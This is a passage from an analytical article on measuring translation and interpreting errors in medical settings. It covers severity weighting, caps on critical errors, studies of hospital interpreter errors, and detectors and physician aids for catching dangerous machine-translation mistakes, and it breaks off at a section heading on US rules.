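Here r is how many errors of each severity the system makes per sheet, and w is the weight. If the weights reflected the average harm each kind of error does, and if harms added up, this would be the expected harm per sheet. A hospital that wanted to do the least harm overall could then pick the system with the lower figure.

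Suppose again that A's omission was a fluke, and that A drops one vital warning in a hundred sheets but makes no other errors. With a critical weight of 25, its expected loss per sheet is 0.01 × 25, or 0.25. With a weight of 100, it is 1. B writes eight awkward sentences on every sheet and loses 8 points per sheet. A now scores better under either weight, and B would score better only if the critical weight were above 800.

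Anyone who would accept 800 awkward sentences to avoid one dangerous bleed will want an even higher weight for critical errors. Those who reject any such trade-off will want a different rule, because in any weighted sum enough small errors outweigh a fatal one. With a critical weight of 25, for example, a fifty-sentence leaflet with 26 awkward sentences scores worse than one that is perfect except for a missing warning. A weight of 100 would create the same problem in longer documents.

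The evaluator can instead set a limit on critical errors, reject any translation or system that exceeds it, and compare only the rest. This is similar to the safety gate that Hussein proposed for voice assistants. Lommel and colleagues note that many quality systems already work this way, and that a single critical error means an automatic fail.

The two rules give different results on real translations. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied both to machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. The first rule used only the total score, and the second also failed any translation with a critical error. In one of Galen's works, six translations scoring between 87 and 94 passed the first rule and failed the second. All three models tested made critical errors in two passages whose translations averaged 86.7 and 89.5. A reader who saw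 only the scores would have had little reason to avoid those passages.

Caps also have problems. A limit of zero makes sense for one document, where it means that nobody should hand out the sheet until someone has fixed it. It does not work for a whole system, because any system or human translator will make a critical error if the hospital tests enough sheets. The hospital must therefore choose a tolerable rate, such as one lost warning per thousand sheets, so a cap still requires choosing a number, as weights do. That number is at least easier to explain to a doctor or a patient than a weight of 25. A cap also does not rank the systems that pass, and whether a system passes can depend heavily on whether an annotator calls an error major or critical.

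A hospital can use both rules by applying the cap first and then ranking the systems that pass by expected loss. This keeps minor errors in the comparison, but having fewer of them can't compensate for a fatal one. For discharge instructions, that seems the better design.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

The weights of 1, 5 and 25 are conventions, and critics can fairly question such round numbers. The best evidence for them comes from ESA, whose annotators mark errors and also set a score by hand. This let Kocmi and colleagues calculate which weights best predicted the scores. With a minor error weighted at 1, the best weight for a major error was 4.8, close to the conventional 5.

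The ratio of 4.8 is reassuring, but it may partly reflect the annotators' training. Before starting, they had to complete a tutorial that showed them what scores to give. For a sentence about a dog that ran outside, a translation with "walked" instead of "ran" (a minor error) was to score 80, and one that left out the dog (a major error) was to score 5. Those deductions of 20 and 95 points have a ratio of 4.75. The annotators were also judging general texts translated from English into German, with no critical severity level. The result supports a weight of about 5 for ordinary major errors, but it doesn't show whether a dangerous omission should have a weight of 25 or 100.

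Organizations can also fit the weights to their own past decisions. Lommel and colleagues describe an organization whose evaluators had marked errors for years but accepted or rejected translations on overall impression. Some translations with two or three errors had failed, while others with twenty had passed. The organization calculated the threshold, in number of errors, that on average separated passes from failures. It tried several sets of weights to find the closest match to that threshold, tested the chosen set on live translations, and asked its evaluators each time whether they agreed with the result. A hospital could do the same with translated sheets that its clinicians had accepted or refused, although the weights would reflect any blind spots those clinicians had.

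Another defence of weighting is that weights should vary with a translation's purpose. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) evaluated English translations of corporate philosophy statements from 33 Japanese companies. Because the statements were meant to appeal to investors, Kayano and Sugawara gave style errors a type weight of 1.5 and accuracy errors 0.7. They used no severity levels, reasoning that the texts contained no high-stakes content such as financial figures. The companies' official translations scored worst, with style errors especially common. For a discharge sheet, accuracy errors should weigh more than style errors.

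If weights depend on purpose, a score means little without them. Scores are not comparable even between years of the same contest. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compares only rankings within each year's WMT contest, because raters, guidelines and subject matter change between years. A hospital can therefore learn almost nothing from a vendor's claim that its system scores 98 on MQM unless it knows who marked the errors, on what texts and with what weights.

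### Short texts and long ones

Dividing the penalty by the number of words allows a text twice as long twice as many errors. Lommel and colleagues report that people don't judge translations this way. One large buyer of translations found its scores too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones. Its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation, but they would fail a seven-page sample for three or four rather than seven. Readers become more alert to errors after they have seen several.

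Lommel and colleagues' multi-range theory uses different methods for texts of different lengths. From a few hundred words to about 5,000, the ordinary formula works, though only near the length for which the user set the limit. For longer texts, they replace the straight line with a logarithmic curve, so that the number of errors tolerated grows more slowly than the text. They fit the curve to surveys in which quality managers said how many errors they would accept at several lengths. Below about 250 words, or one page, they consider a sample's score meaningless. There they recommend statistical quality control, which factories use to judge a large batch from a few items. It gives the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting the batch instead of a quality score.

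A discharge sheet is well within the shortest range. If it has 120 words, one major error adds 42 penalty points per thousand words, and B's eight minor errors add 67. Both systems fail even the lenient limit of 28 for technical help texts. The theory makes an exception for samples that cover the entire text, so a hospital can still score this sheet on its own, but it can't use the result to judge the system. A later section discusses how many sheets that would take.

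The theory fits critical errors less well. Tolerance for clumsy phrasing may reasonably depend on length, but dividing by length dilutes a lost warning just as the plain average did. With a weight of 25, the lost warning lowers the score of a 120-word sheet to 79. In a 2,500-word booklet, the same error leaves a score of 99, the usual pass mark on the unstretched scale. Even the logarithmic curve would allow more errors in the booklet than on the sheet. A cap on critical errors per document, whatever its length, would fail both the sheet and the booklet.

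## The case for judging errors by their consequences

A cap on critical errors only works if someone can identify which errors are critical. Translation annotators mostly decide from the text, by how much the meaning has changed. Researchers who study hospital interpreters instead ask a doctor whether the error could have changed the patient's care.

The studies compare professional interpreters with ad hoc interpreters. A professional interpreter is trained to interpret speech between languages or does it as a job. An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who steps in, such as a relative or a bilingual nurse.

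### How the interpreter studies work

Researchers record real medical visits and transcribe what everyone said in both languages. They mark each place in the transcript where the interpreter's version departs from what the speaker said. Someone with medical training then judges whether the departure could have affected care.

Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) illustrate the method in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*. They taped 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in California in 2005. A professional interpreter was in the room for 5 visits and on a video screen for 22. In the other 5, the interpreter was an adult child of the patient or, once, a nurse. The researchers divided the transcripts into "text units", stretches of talk that end when the speaker pauses or someone else starts speaking.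 Two behavioural scientists labelled each unit as accurate or by its type of error, and two physicians then rated how much each error mattered. The four coders were not told which kind of interpreter they were reading, but some transcripts must have revealed it, such as one in which a daughter answers for her mother.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), one annotator usually marks an error and grades its severity in the same pass. If different people do the two steps, a linguist can mark a changed dose without knowing whether it is dangerous, and a doctor can judge the danger without checking every sentence. Harmless errors also stay on record, so researchers can calculate what fraction of errors are harmful.

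The table shows the types of error, with examples from Nápoles and colleagues.

| Type | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something the speaker said | The clinician's remark that the patient has no infection disappears |
| Addition | Puts in something nobody said | A patient with blocked ears becomes "deaf" |
| Substitution | Replaces a word or phrase and changes the meaning | "They gave me a medicine" becomes "they changed her medicine" |
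| Editorialization | Adds a personal opinion | "That doesn't make sense for diabetes though" |
| False fluency | Uses a wrong word, or one that does not exist | A blood pressure of 100 over 60 becomes 100 over 610 |
| Answering for patient or clinician | Answers a question instead of interpreting it | Asked how often the chest pain comes, the interpreter replies without asking the patient |

The first five types come from earlier work, including the best-known study of this kind, *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores, Laws and colleagues, 2003). Nápoles and colleagues added the last type after seeing it in their own transcripts, where it occurred in 16% of text units with ad hoc interpreters and about 1% with professionals. The interpreter's answer may well be correct, since a daughter often knows about her mother's chest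 pain, but the doctor never hears the mother describe it.

Some studies use fewer categories. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of 20 patients in an Iranian emergency department, used only omission, addition and mistranslation. Omissions and additions were more frequent from Azeri into Persian than from Persian into Azeri, so anyone relying on the Persian got the less faithful version.

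Nápoles and colleagues counted only one error per text unit, the one that departed furthest from the speaker's meaning. Since a unit could be a phrase or several paragraphs, a long answer that lost three facts counts as one error. The true number of errors may therefore be higher than they reported.

### Rating what an error could do

Nápoles and colleagues took their severity scale from Francesca Gany, a physician who ran several experiments on interpreting in New York. The scale has five levels: clinically insignificant, mildly significant, moderately significant, highly significant and potentially life-threatening. They dropped the top level because no error in the visits they studied reached it.

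In one highly significant error, the doctor said that the patient could take two extra-strength tablets of Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen, every six hours. The interpreter said every four hours, which could mean as much as 6 grams a day. In a moderately significant error, a patient who was short of breath said that his chest did not hurt, but the interpreter reported chest pain.

A judge who looks only at the text could easily rank the chest error as worse than the Tylenol error. The Tylenol sentence has a single wrong number, which is off by two, while the chest sentence says the opposite of what the patient said. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), which compares human and machine interpreting between English and Chinese, uses a codebook that classifies errors from the text in this way. A shift of meaning is minor if the listener can still recover the gist with little effort,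 and a reversed negation is major. That rule is sensible for someone following a speech, but a patient can recover the gist of the Tylenol sentence and still take too much.

Doctors know things that the text doesn't state, but the right rating may also depend on the particular patient, as it did with the lost ibuprofen warning. A doctor who rates an error without the patient's chart has to imagine either a typical patient or the one the error could harm most.

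The share of errors judged serious also depends on the threshold. Flores and colleagues counted any error with a potential clinical consequence, which meant that it could alter the medical history, tests, treatment, the parent's understanding or the plans for follow-up. In their 2003 study, 63% of errors met that standard. Nápoles and colleagues counted an error as serious only if it was moderately or highly significant, and 7.1% of errors in their 2015 study qualified. The different thresholds could explain most of that gap, so the figures don't show that interpreters became nine times safer between the two studies.

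### Why a share of errors is not a rate of harm

Flores and colleagues recorded 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's clinic and found 396 interpreting errors, about 31 per visit. Omissions made up 52%. The errors with potential consequences included an omitted question about drug allergies and an instruction to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into a child's ears.

The study's most quoted result is that 77% of the errors by ad hoc interpreters had potential consequences, against 53% of those by the hospital's own interpreters. It sounds as if hospital interpreters were clearly safer. But the percentages describe the average error, and a patient is exposed to all the errors in a visit. The number that matters to the patient is

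consequential errors per visit = errors per visit × share with potential consequences

The study's counts allow anyone to work this out.

| | Ad hoc interpreters | Hospital interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 7 | 6 |
| Errors | 165 | 231 |
| Errors per visit | 23.6 | 38.5 |
| Share with potential consequences | 77% | 53% |
| Consequential errors per visit | 18 | 20.5 |

The number of consequential errors was slightly higher in visits with hospital interpreters because those visits had many more errors overall. Consequential errors were a smaller share of all errors because the total included many harmless ones.

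Clinicians made many of the errors counted under hospital interpreters, so the count does not show that those interpreters were more dangerous. In *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of 37 studies, Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023) report that when a hospital interpreter was involved, 76% of the false fluency came from healthcare providers, meaning doctors and nurses attempting to speak Spanish. In 58% of these instances the interpreter was out of the room or working by telephone, and in the other 42% the interpreter did not correct the mistake.

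False fluency made up 16% of all errors in the study, or about 63. Even if all of these occurred in the hospital group, the clinicians' portion would be at most 48. Subtracting 48 consequential errors would leave the hospital group with 12.5 per visit, well below the ad hoc interpreters' 18. The true figure for the hospital interpreters is between 12.5 and 20.5, so the study's data can't show which group did more harm per visit. The comparison would be weak anyway, because it rests on thirteen visits of different lengths, about different illnesses.

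The percentage of a translation system's errors that are dangerous can mislead evaluators about its safety. Suppose that System A omits one vital warning across a hundred discharge sheets and makes no other errors, while System B omits ten vital warnings across the same sheets and translates 990 other sentences clumsily. All of System A's errors are dangerous, compared with only 1% of System B's, yet System B puts ten times as many patients at risk. As systems become more fluent and make fewer trivial errors, the dangerous percentage can rise even as the number of dangerous errors falls.

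### What training changes

Flores and another team repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2012, with 57 visits to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Flores writes in Physician's Weekly that 20 visits had professional interpreters, 27 had ad hoc interpreters and 10 had none. The team counted 1,884 errors and judged that 18% had potential consequences, such as a mix-up between tablespoons and teaspoons of medicine. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with none.

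These figures are again shares of errors, but readers soon took them for rates. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* reported that ad hoc interpreters' errors were clinically significant "in nearly twice as many instances". A digest on the website of the International Medical Interpreters Association (IMIA) went further, saying that ad hoc interpreters "make nearly twice as many" such errors. That follows only if both groups make the same number of errors per visit.

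The result on training is stronger because both the number of errors and the share with potential consequences were lower among better-trained interpreters. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors had potential consequences. For those with less training, the figures were 33 errors and 12%. Multiplying the median by the share gives a rough estimate of about one potentially consequential error in every four visits for the well-trained group and four per visit for the others. Years of experience made no such difference. Interpreters were not randomly assigned to training, so the better ones may have sought out more of it.

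Scripted visits avoid some of these problems because every interpreter faces the same content, so their error counts can be compared fairly. IMIA's digest includes two experiments by Gany and colleagues. In one, interpreters worked through nine cancer consultations with identical scripts, and a linguist and two medical providers scored the transcripts. Trained interpreters were 70% less likely than untrained ones to make clinical errors. Errors became more likely as the idea to convey got longer, and less likely when the speaker used precise vocabulary.

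The other experiment tested remote simultaneous interpreting, in which the interpreter listens from elsewhere and speaks almost at the same time as the doctor or patient. The more usual methods produced potential errors of moderate or greater significance at 12 times the rate of this method. Kwan and colleagues suggest that simultaneous interpreters do better because they don't have to hold long statements in memory.

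### Common errors and dangerous ones

In the 2015 study by Nápoles and colleagues, the share of serious errors understates professionals' advantage. Serious errors in this table are those that were moderately or highly significant.

| | Ad hoc | Professional, in person | Professional, by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Text units with an error | 54% | 25% | 23% |
| Errors per visit | 64 | 26 | 19 |
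| Share of errors that were serious | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| Serious errors per visit | about 5 | about 0.8 | about 1.3 |

The shares in the fourth row did not differ significantly. A reader who stopped there might think that a daughter was about as safe as a professional on a screen. Per visit, the ad hoc interpreters made roughly four times as many serious errors as the video interpreters did, because they made so many more errors altogether. (The professionals had completed a 40-hour course, which would have put them in the less-trained group in Massachusetts.)

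The freely available manuscript contains impossible numbers for the statistical models behind these comparisons. The "odds ratio" for an error with an in-person professional, compared with an ad hoc interpreter, is printed as −1.25, but an odds ratio cannot be negative. Dividing the number of units with an error by the number without gives odds of 0.33 for in-person professionals (129 to 389) and 1.19 for ad hoc interpreters (321 to 269), so the ratio is 0.28. The printed figure makes sense as the logarithm of an odds ratio, since e^(−1.25) is 0.29. The odds ratio in the published abstract of the same paper is 0.25, after adjustment for the length and complexity of the visit and other factors.

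The manuscript and the published version conflict on serious errors. The manuscript gives −0.06, which, read as a logarithm, is an odds ratio of 0.94, or almost no difference, although its text describes the difference as significant. The published version gives an odds ratio of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.99), which fits the raw counts better. But the interval only just excludes 1, and the in-person visits contained only about four serious errors. The study is therefore good evidence that untrained interpreters make more errors overall, but rather weak evidence about serious errors.

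The types of error also differed in how often they were serious.

| Type | Errors | Share serious | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 565 | 6.0% | 34 |
| Answering for patient or clinician | 115 | 8.7% | 10 |
| Substitution | 108 | 13.0% | 14 |
| False fluency | 39 | 5.1% | 2 |
| Editorialization | 28 | 0% | 0 |
| Addition | 16 | 12.5% | 2 |

A substitution was twice as likely to be serious as an omission. This makes sense because much of what interpreters leave out is repetition or small talk, while a substitution replaces a true statement with a false one. But omissions accounted for 34 of the 62 serious errors, so a hospital that wants fewer serious errors overall still has to deal with them. The figure for additions comes from only two errors and means little.

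Patients and clinicians were poor judges of these errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, patients gave ad hoc and in-person professional interpreters the same average rating, 3.4, although the ad hoc interpreters made errors in twice as large a share of text units. Patients rated video interpreters 4.3. Clinicians' ratings did not differ significantly across interpreter types, and they rated ad hoc interpreters highest on average, at 3.5. When the physicians on the research team read the transcripts, they gave ad hoc interpreters 1.6 for conveying what clinicians had said, and video interpreters 3.2. Nápoles and colleagues suggest that a busy clinician may be content to have any interpreter at all. Patients and clinicians also cannot check the interpreting, since each understands only half of the conversation. A hospital that evaluates a translation tool by user satisfaction will have the same problem.

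### Helpful departures and lost tone

Interpreters sometimes improve communication by changing the words. *How effective is communication in the ICU* summarises a study of conferences between intensive-care staff and patients' families, in which interpreters altered 55% of 583 passages. The researchers judged that 93% of the alterations interfered with the aims of the conference and 7% furthered them. Counting every alteration as an error would penalise interpreters even for the helpful 7%, whereas judging alterations by their consequences can give credit for them.

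Some losses in interpretation have serious consequences but leave almost no trace in a transcript. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* (Ta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines 27 consultations in Wisconsin. Hmong patients often described pain by telling a story, and showed its severity by drawing out a sound, raising their voice or repeating a word. Interpreters shortened the stories and often failed to convey the severity expressed by the patient's voice. An evaluator using the ordinary error categories would mark a missing piece of the story as an omission, but would have no category for a correct translation of "it hurts" spoken in a flat tone, even though a doctor might treat the pain less urgently as a result.

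### Potential harm and actual harm

These studies estimate what errors could do, but they did not check whether patients actually took too much acetaminophen. An error with potential consequences may cause no harm because the pharmacist corrects the dose, or because the doctor finds the answer odd and asks again. The 63% figure from 2003 therefore does not mean that 63% of errors hurt someone.

An error can also spread further than the judges assumed. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In simulated visits with 20 planted interpreter errors, one product carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. Omissions got through most often, six of nine with one product and seven of nine with the other. In one visit, the patient reported not hearing well, and the interpreter left it out.

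The interpreter's mistakes in translating the patient's words reached the note in 8 of 10 cases with one product and in all 10 with the other. Mistakes in translating the clinician's words did so in only 3 and 2 cases, presumably because the programs also picked up the clinician's own English. A mistake that a doctor would rate as mild in conversation can thus enter the medical record, where the next doctor has no reason to question it.

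### Which categories carry over to machines

The error categories of omission, addition and substitution apply unchanged to machine translation. A discharge sheet that has lost its ibuprofen warning contains an omission, whether a person or a program translated it. False fluency applies only in part. Programs produce wrong or invented words, but an evaluator could equally well classify these as mistranslations.

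Editorialization and answering for the patient mostly don't apply to machine translation, because a translation program doesn't form opinions about the patient's diabetes or remember the mother's chest pain. If a chatbot replied to a question in the text instead of translating it, the error would resemble an interpreter answering for the patient, but the reply would not be based on any knowledge of the patient.

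The biggest loss with machine translation is the request for clarification, which counts as accurate interpreting. Interpreters in the visits that Nápoles and colleagues taped asked for clarification in 8% to 12% of text units, for instance to check whether a cough medicine should be taken two or four times a day. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) argues that machine interpreting systems have no principled way to ask for clarification or repair a mistake, and that this is a safety problem in medical and legal settings. A program given an ambiguous dose will usually choose one meaning and continue. If it guesses correctly, the evaluator records an accurate translation, with no sign that it was a guess.

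Machines may also make a different mix of errors from human interpreters. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* found that an interpreting app rarely omitted or added anything. More often it misheard, once turning "little one" into "Italy won". Even a short omission can be grave. In *Wearable Real-Time Translation in Rhinology*, a device missed the word "not" and reversed an instruction. Machine translation of speech uses a chain of programs. *Evaluating LingualAI* points out that errors can enter when the system captures the speech, tidies the text, translates it or reads it aloud, and that early errors can grow worse later in the chain. The interpreter categories describe only the result. A doctor can use them to judge how dangerous the missing "not" is, but an engineer also needs to know that the device lost the word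 while capturing the speech.

Machine translation also tends to repeat its errors. Suppose 5,000 patients a year receive a sheet with the same ibuprofen warning. If human translators handled each copy separately and omitted the warning once in a thousand times, about five patients would miss it. A program will usually translate the same sentence in much the same way each time, so either nearly all the patients get the warning or nearly all miss it. However, the hospital can correct a standard sentence once and protect all later patients.

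The interpreter studies count errors per visit, which works because each visit has one patient. Someone evaluating machine translation also has to consider how many people will receive the same error. A mildly significant mistake in a hospital's standard sheet could do more harm in a year than a highly significant one in a letter to a single patient.

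## The case for catching critical errors before anyone acts on them

A mistake in a hospital's standard discharge sheet hurts nobody if someone corrects it before the first patient reads it. The fourth view of evaluation therefore focuses on the errors that reach the reader, and evaluates the translation system together with whatever check follows it. The check may be a program, a doctor who reads only English or a professional translator.

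Checking translations before anyone acts on them can change which system a hospital should buy. If a reviewer notices that System A dropped the ibuprofen warning and adds it, the patient gets ten good sentences after one repair, while System B's sheet needs eight repairs. System A is the better choice if the check is dependable, but may well be the more dangerous one otherwise.

### What a checker looks for

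A checker needs to know which errors count. Al Sharou and Specia tested and extended a list that researchers had drawn up for a detection contest at WMT in 2021. The original list has five categories, and each covers content that the translation changes, adds or leaves out:

- Toxicity: abuse or profanity appears, disappears or turns into something else.
- Health and safety: the change puts the reader at risk.
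- Names: a person, place or organisation is wrong or missing.
- Sentiment and negation: a "not" vanishes, or praise becomes criticism.
- Numbers, dates, times and units.

Al Sharou and Specia added one category for instructions that no longer produce the intended result and another for any other critical change of meaning. In their examples, Google Translate dropped the "not" when translating a question about restaurants that do not serve pork into Arabic, and in Chinese it turned GERD, a form of acid reflux, into "root disease". The lost ibuprofen warning would be a health and safety error.

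Annotators who use the list of critical errors ignore all lesser ones, which saves effort. Three translators each for Chinese, Italian and Arabic applied it to machine translations of 100 Wikipedia comments, many of them offensive. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a critical error and less well on which kind. On average, they marked between 16 and 39 toxicity errors per language but less than one health and safety error. The categories clearly suit online comments, but this exercise leaves their use on medical text mostly untested.

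In the 2021 contest, programs received a sentence and its translation and had to decide whether the translation contained at least one critical error. Three professional translators had labelled each example. In the English-to-German training data, about 28% of the translations contained a critical error according to at least two of the three.

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) built a newer English-to-German test for the same question in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*. They took sentences from British government guidance and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, translated them with the commercial system DeepL, and had the language model GPT-4o plant errors, for example by changing a number, flipping a negation or removing a safety phrase. Half of the sentence-translation pairs contain an error. People verified the 1,000 test pairs, but only language models checked the 8,000 training pairs.

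Chopra and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each test pair from 1 to 5 on qualities such as severity and subtlety, and combined the ratings into one score for risk and another for how hard the error is to detect. The risk score is 0.6 times severity plus 0.4 times the change in meaning. The printed formula for difficulty seems to contain a mistake, because it includes the term 0.35 × (6 − O), where O is 1 for a very obvious error and 5 for an extremely subtle one. This term rates obvious errors as harder to detect.

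### What gets past the check

Two measures describe a detector. Recall is the share of critical errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. A flag on a segment with no critical error is a false alarm. The danger that remains after the check is

residual risk = rate of critical errors × (1 − recall)

Suppose that 2% of segments contain a critical error and the check catches 80% of them. Out of 1,000 segments, 20 have a critical error, and the check catches 16 and misses 4. If each segment is one sentence, those 1,000 segments make up 100 ten-sentence discharge sheets. About four of those sheets would reach patients with a critical error, compared with about twenty without the check.

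The formula also shows why a better translation system is not always safer when combined with a check. If the system makes critical errors in only 1% of segments and the check catches half of them, 5 segments per 1,000 still get through with a critical error. The check could easily miss that many if the better system's remaining errors are fluent and hard to spot.

A program can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, but it will also raise false alarms. The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how rare critical errors are. The table assumes a detector that catches 80% of critical errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other segments.

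| Critical errors per 1,000 segments | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (as in the 2025 test) | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |
| 280 (as in the 2021 training data) | 224 | 56 | 72 | 76% |
| 20 (the hospital example) | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |

The same detector looks excellent on a balanced test, but in the hospital it raises six false alarms for every error it catches. If the flags are spread randomly, about 70 of the 100 sheets will have at least one, so most patients will wait for a reviewer.

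Checking only the flagged sentences still saves work. If each check takes two minutes, the 114 flagged sentences take under four hours, while all 1,000 would take more than 33. The hospital can adjust the detector's sensitivity, but a more sensitive detector raises more false alarms as it catches more errors. The hospital therefore has to decide how many wasted checks one caught error is worth, which is a value judgement like choosing a severity weight.

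Published scores need reading with this in mind. Chopra and colleagues trained the same language model, XLM-R, on each of the two datasets. Its F1 for critical errors, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59 on the 2021 data and 0.91 on their own. They credit balanced labels and cleaner annotation. Balance in the test set probably explains only a small part of the gain, because the detector in the table would go from an F1 of 0.78 to 0.84 if the share of errors rose from 28% to 50%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that some may not resemble real translation errors. Every test pair also has a German sentence to inspect, so a sentence that has disappeared altogether, like the ibuprofen warning, never comes up. (Detectors have particular trouble with omissions, as the next section explains.)

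### Two aids for doctors who cannot read the translation

Doctors often have to decide whether to hand over a translation in a language they don't know. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of helping them decide. They showed 65 physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions with Google Translate's Chinese versions. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

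The physicians did this first without help and then again with one of the two aids, assigned at random. Thirty-five saw Google Translate's back-translation of the Chinese into English. The other 30 saw a message based on the score from a quality estimation program, a 2021 version of COMET. The researchers had converted its scores into three messages: the meaning is consistent with the original, most of it is preserved, or significant parts are missing.

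Three bilingual physicians supplied the correct answers. They judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and agreed that nine carried a moderate, high or life-threatening clinical risk. That rate is much higher than usual because the researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences. In an earlier study they cite, 2% of Google Translate's Spanish sentences and 8% of its Chinese ones risked clinically significant harm.

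The main score rewarded correct decisions and penalised wrong ones, in proportion to the physician's confidence:

score = average over sentences of (± confidence / 5)

The score is positive for a correct decision and negative for a wrong one. With quality estimation, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently in percentage points. With back-translation, it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which is not a significant change. Even the better result is modest, since a physician who always reported a confidence of 3 would score 19.6 by being right about two-thirds of the time.

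Back-translation was a much better aid for the risky sentences. The table shows the share of physicians in each group who decided correctly on seven of the sentences.

| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Back-translation | Quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics with their doses | High | 94% | 53% |
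| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting as a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with an opioid painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, similar painkillers and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

A doctor who sees a garbled dose in English can tell that something is wrong and how much it matters. A quality label shows only the program's rating, which was often too high here. Of the nine risky translations, two received the best label, five the middle one and only two the worst.

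These counts allow a rough test of the program as a detector. If a hospital had held back every translation below the best label, it would have caught seven of the nine risky ones, or 78%, close to the recall in the worked example. It would also have held back seven of the 19 less risky ones, a false-alarm rate of 37%. At that rate, a hospital with critical errors in 2% of its segments would get about 360 false alarms for every 16 errors caught.

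Quality estimation did better overall because it helped physicians accept good translations. Physicians who used back-translation were better at judging inadequate translations but worse at judging adequate ones. When a physician rejects a good translation, the patient may go home with nothing to read in Chinese. Back-translation can also mislead physicians, because it may introduce an error that wasn't in the Chinese or correct one that was.

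Afterwards, the physicians rated their confidence in using the quality estimation system at 2.6 out of 5 and in using Google Translate with back-translation at 1.6, even though back-translation was better at catching dangerous errors. When asked what they wanted instead, they most often chose a plain yes or no, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories relevant to medicine.

The experiment tested older systems, so its percentages should not be applied to current ones. Newer translation systems make fewer errors, and newer evaluators can often both score an error and describe it, which might combine the advantages of the two aids. The experiment also covered only one language pair. The physicians were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient and to ignore legal concerns, so doctors in practice might reject more translations.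 The lesson more likely to hold for newer systems is that an aid can improve decisions on average while doing worse on the sentences that could hurt someone.

### Flagging radiology reports for review

In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) tested more recent tools on a harder kind of text. They used DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English in January 2026. Eight radiologists at Heidelberg University Hospital compared the translations with the originals, scored them from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and corrected what they thought was wrong. All eight read the same 30 reports, and each of the other 280 had one reader.

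The radiologists gave a 4 or 5 in 65% of their evaluations and a 1 or 2 in 11%. Some of the errors were serious, including two that read like ordinary radiology. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", a German term for increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system, and in another report it named the wrong joint.

Seibold and colleagues then tested whether software could pick out the reports that needed review, using the 30 that all eight radiologists had read. They first counted a report as needing review if at least one radiologist had scored it 1 or 2, which applied to 18 of them. They measured AUC, the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen report that needs review as more suspect than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The tools included BLEU, a quality estimation version of COMET and two LLM judges. Their AUCs ranged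 from 0.51 to 0.65, and none was significantly better than guessing.

Under a stricter definition that required low scores from two radiologists, eight reports needed review. The LLM judges now did noticeably better, at 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.77 for GPT-5.1, while the conventional metrics stayed at or below 0.64. With so few reports, the uncertainty is large, and the plausible range for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.60 to 0.96. Both judges are also older than the models that led the 2026 WMT contest.

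It may have been nearly impossible to predict which reports met the first definition, because the radiologists' scores for the same report barely agreed, and one low score could reflect a strict reader as much as a bad translation. Seibold and colleagues defend the definition as cautious because a hospital should not ignore a single expert's concern. But if 18 of 30 reports need review, even a perfect screen would reduce the reading by only 40%, and a hospital might as well have someone check every report.

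A tool that points to the suspect phrase would help a reviewer more than one that flags a whole report, which could be over 1,500 words long. Seibold and colleagues trained a model on the radiologists' corrections to predict which 16-token stretches of text (roughly a dozen words) a reader would change. On the shared reports, it reached an AUC of 0.73 for stretches that at least six of the eight radiologists had edited. That is good enough to help a reviewer decide where to look first, but too weak to decide what to skip. The model also predicts edits of any kind, whether they fix a clumsy abbreviation or a wrong diagnosis.

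Seibold and colleagues argue that corrections are a better basis for such a tool than scores, because the readers agreed much more closely on corrections. The corrected versions of a report had an average BLEU of 83 out of 100 when compared with one another. This figure probably overstates the agreement, since all eight started from the same DeepL text and every phrase that nobody changed counts as a match.

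### What US rules require

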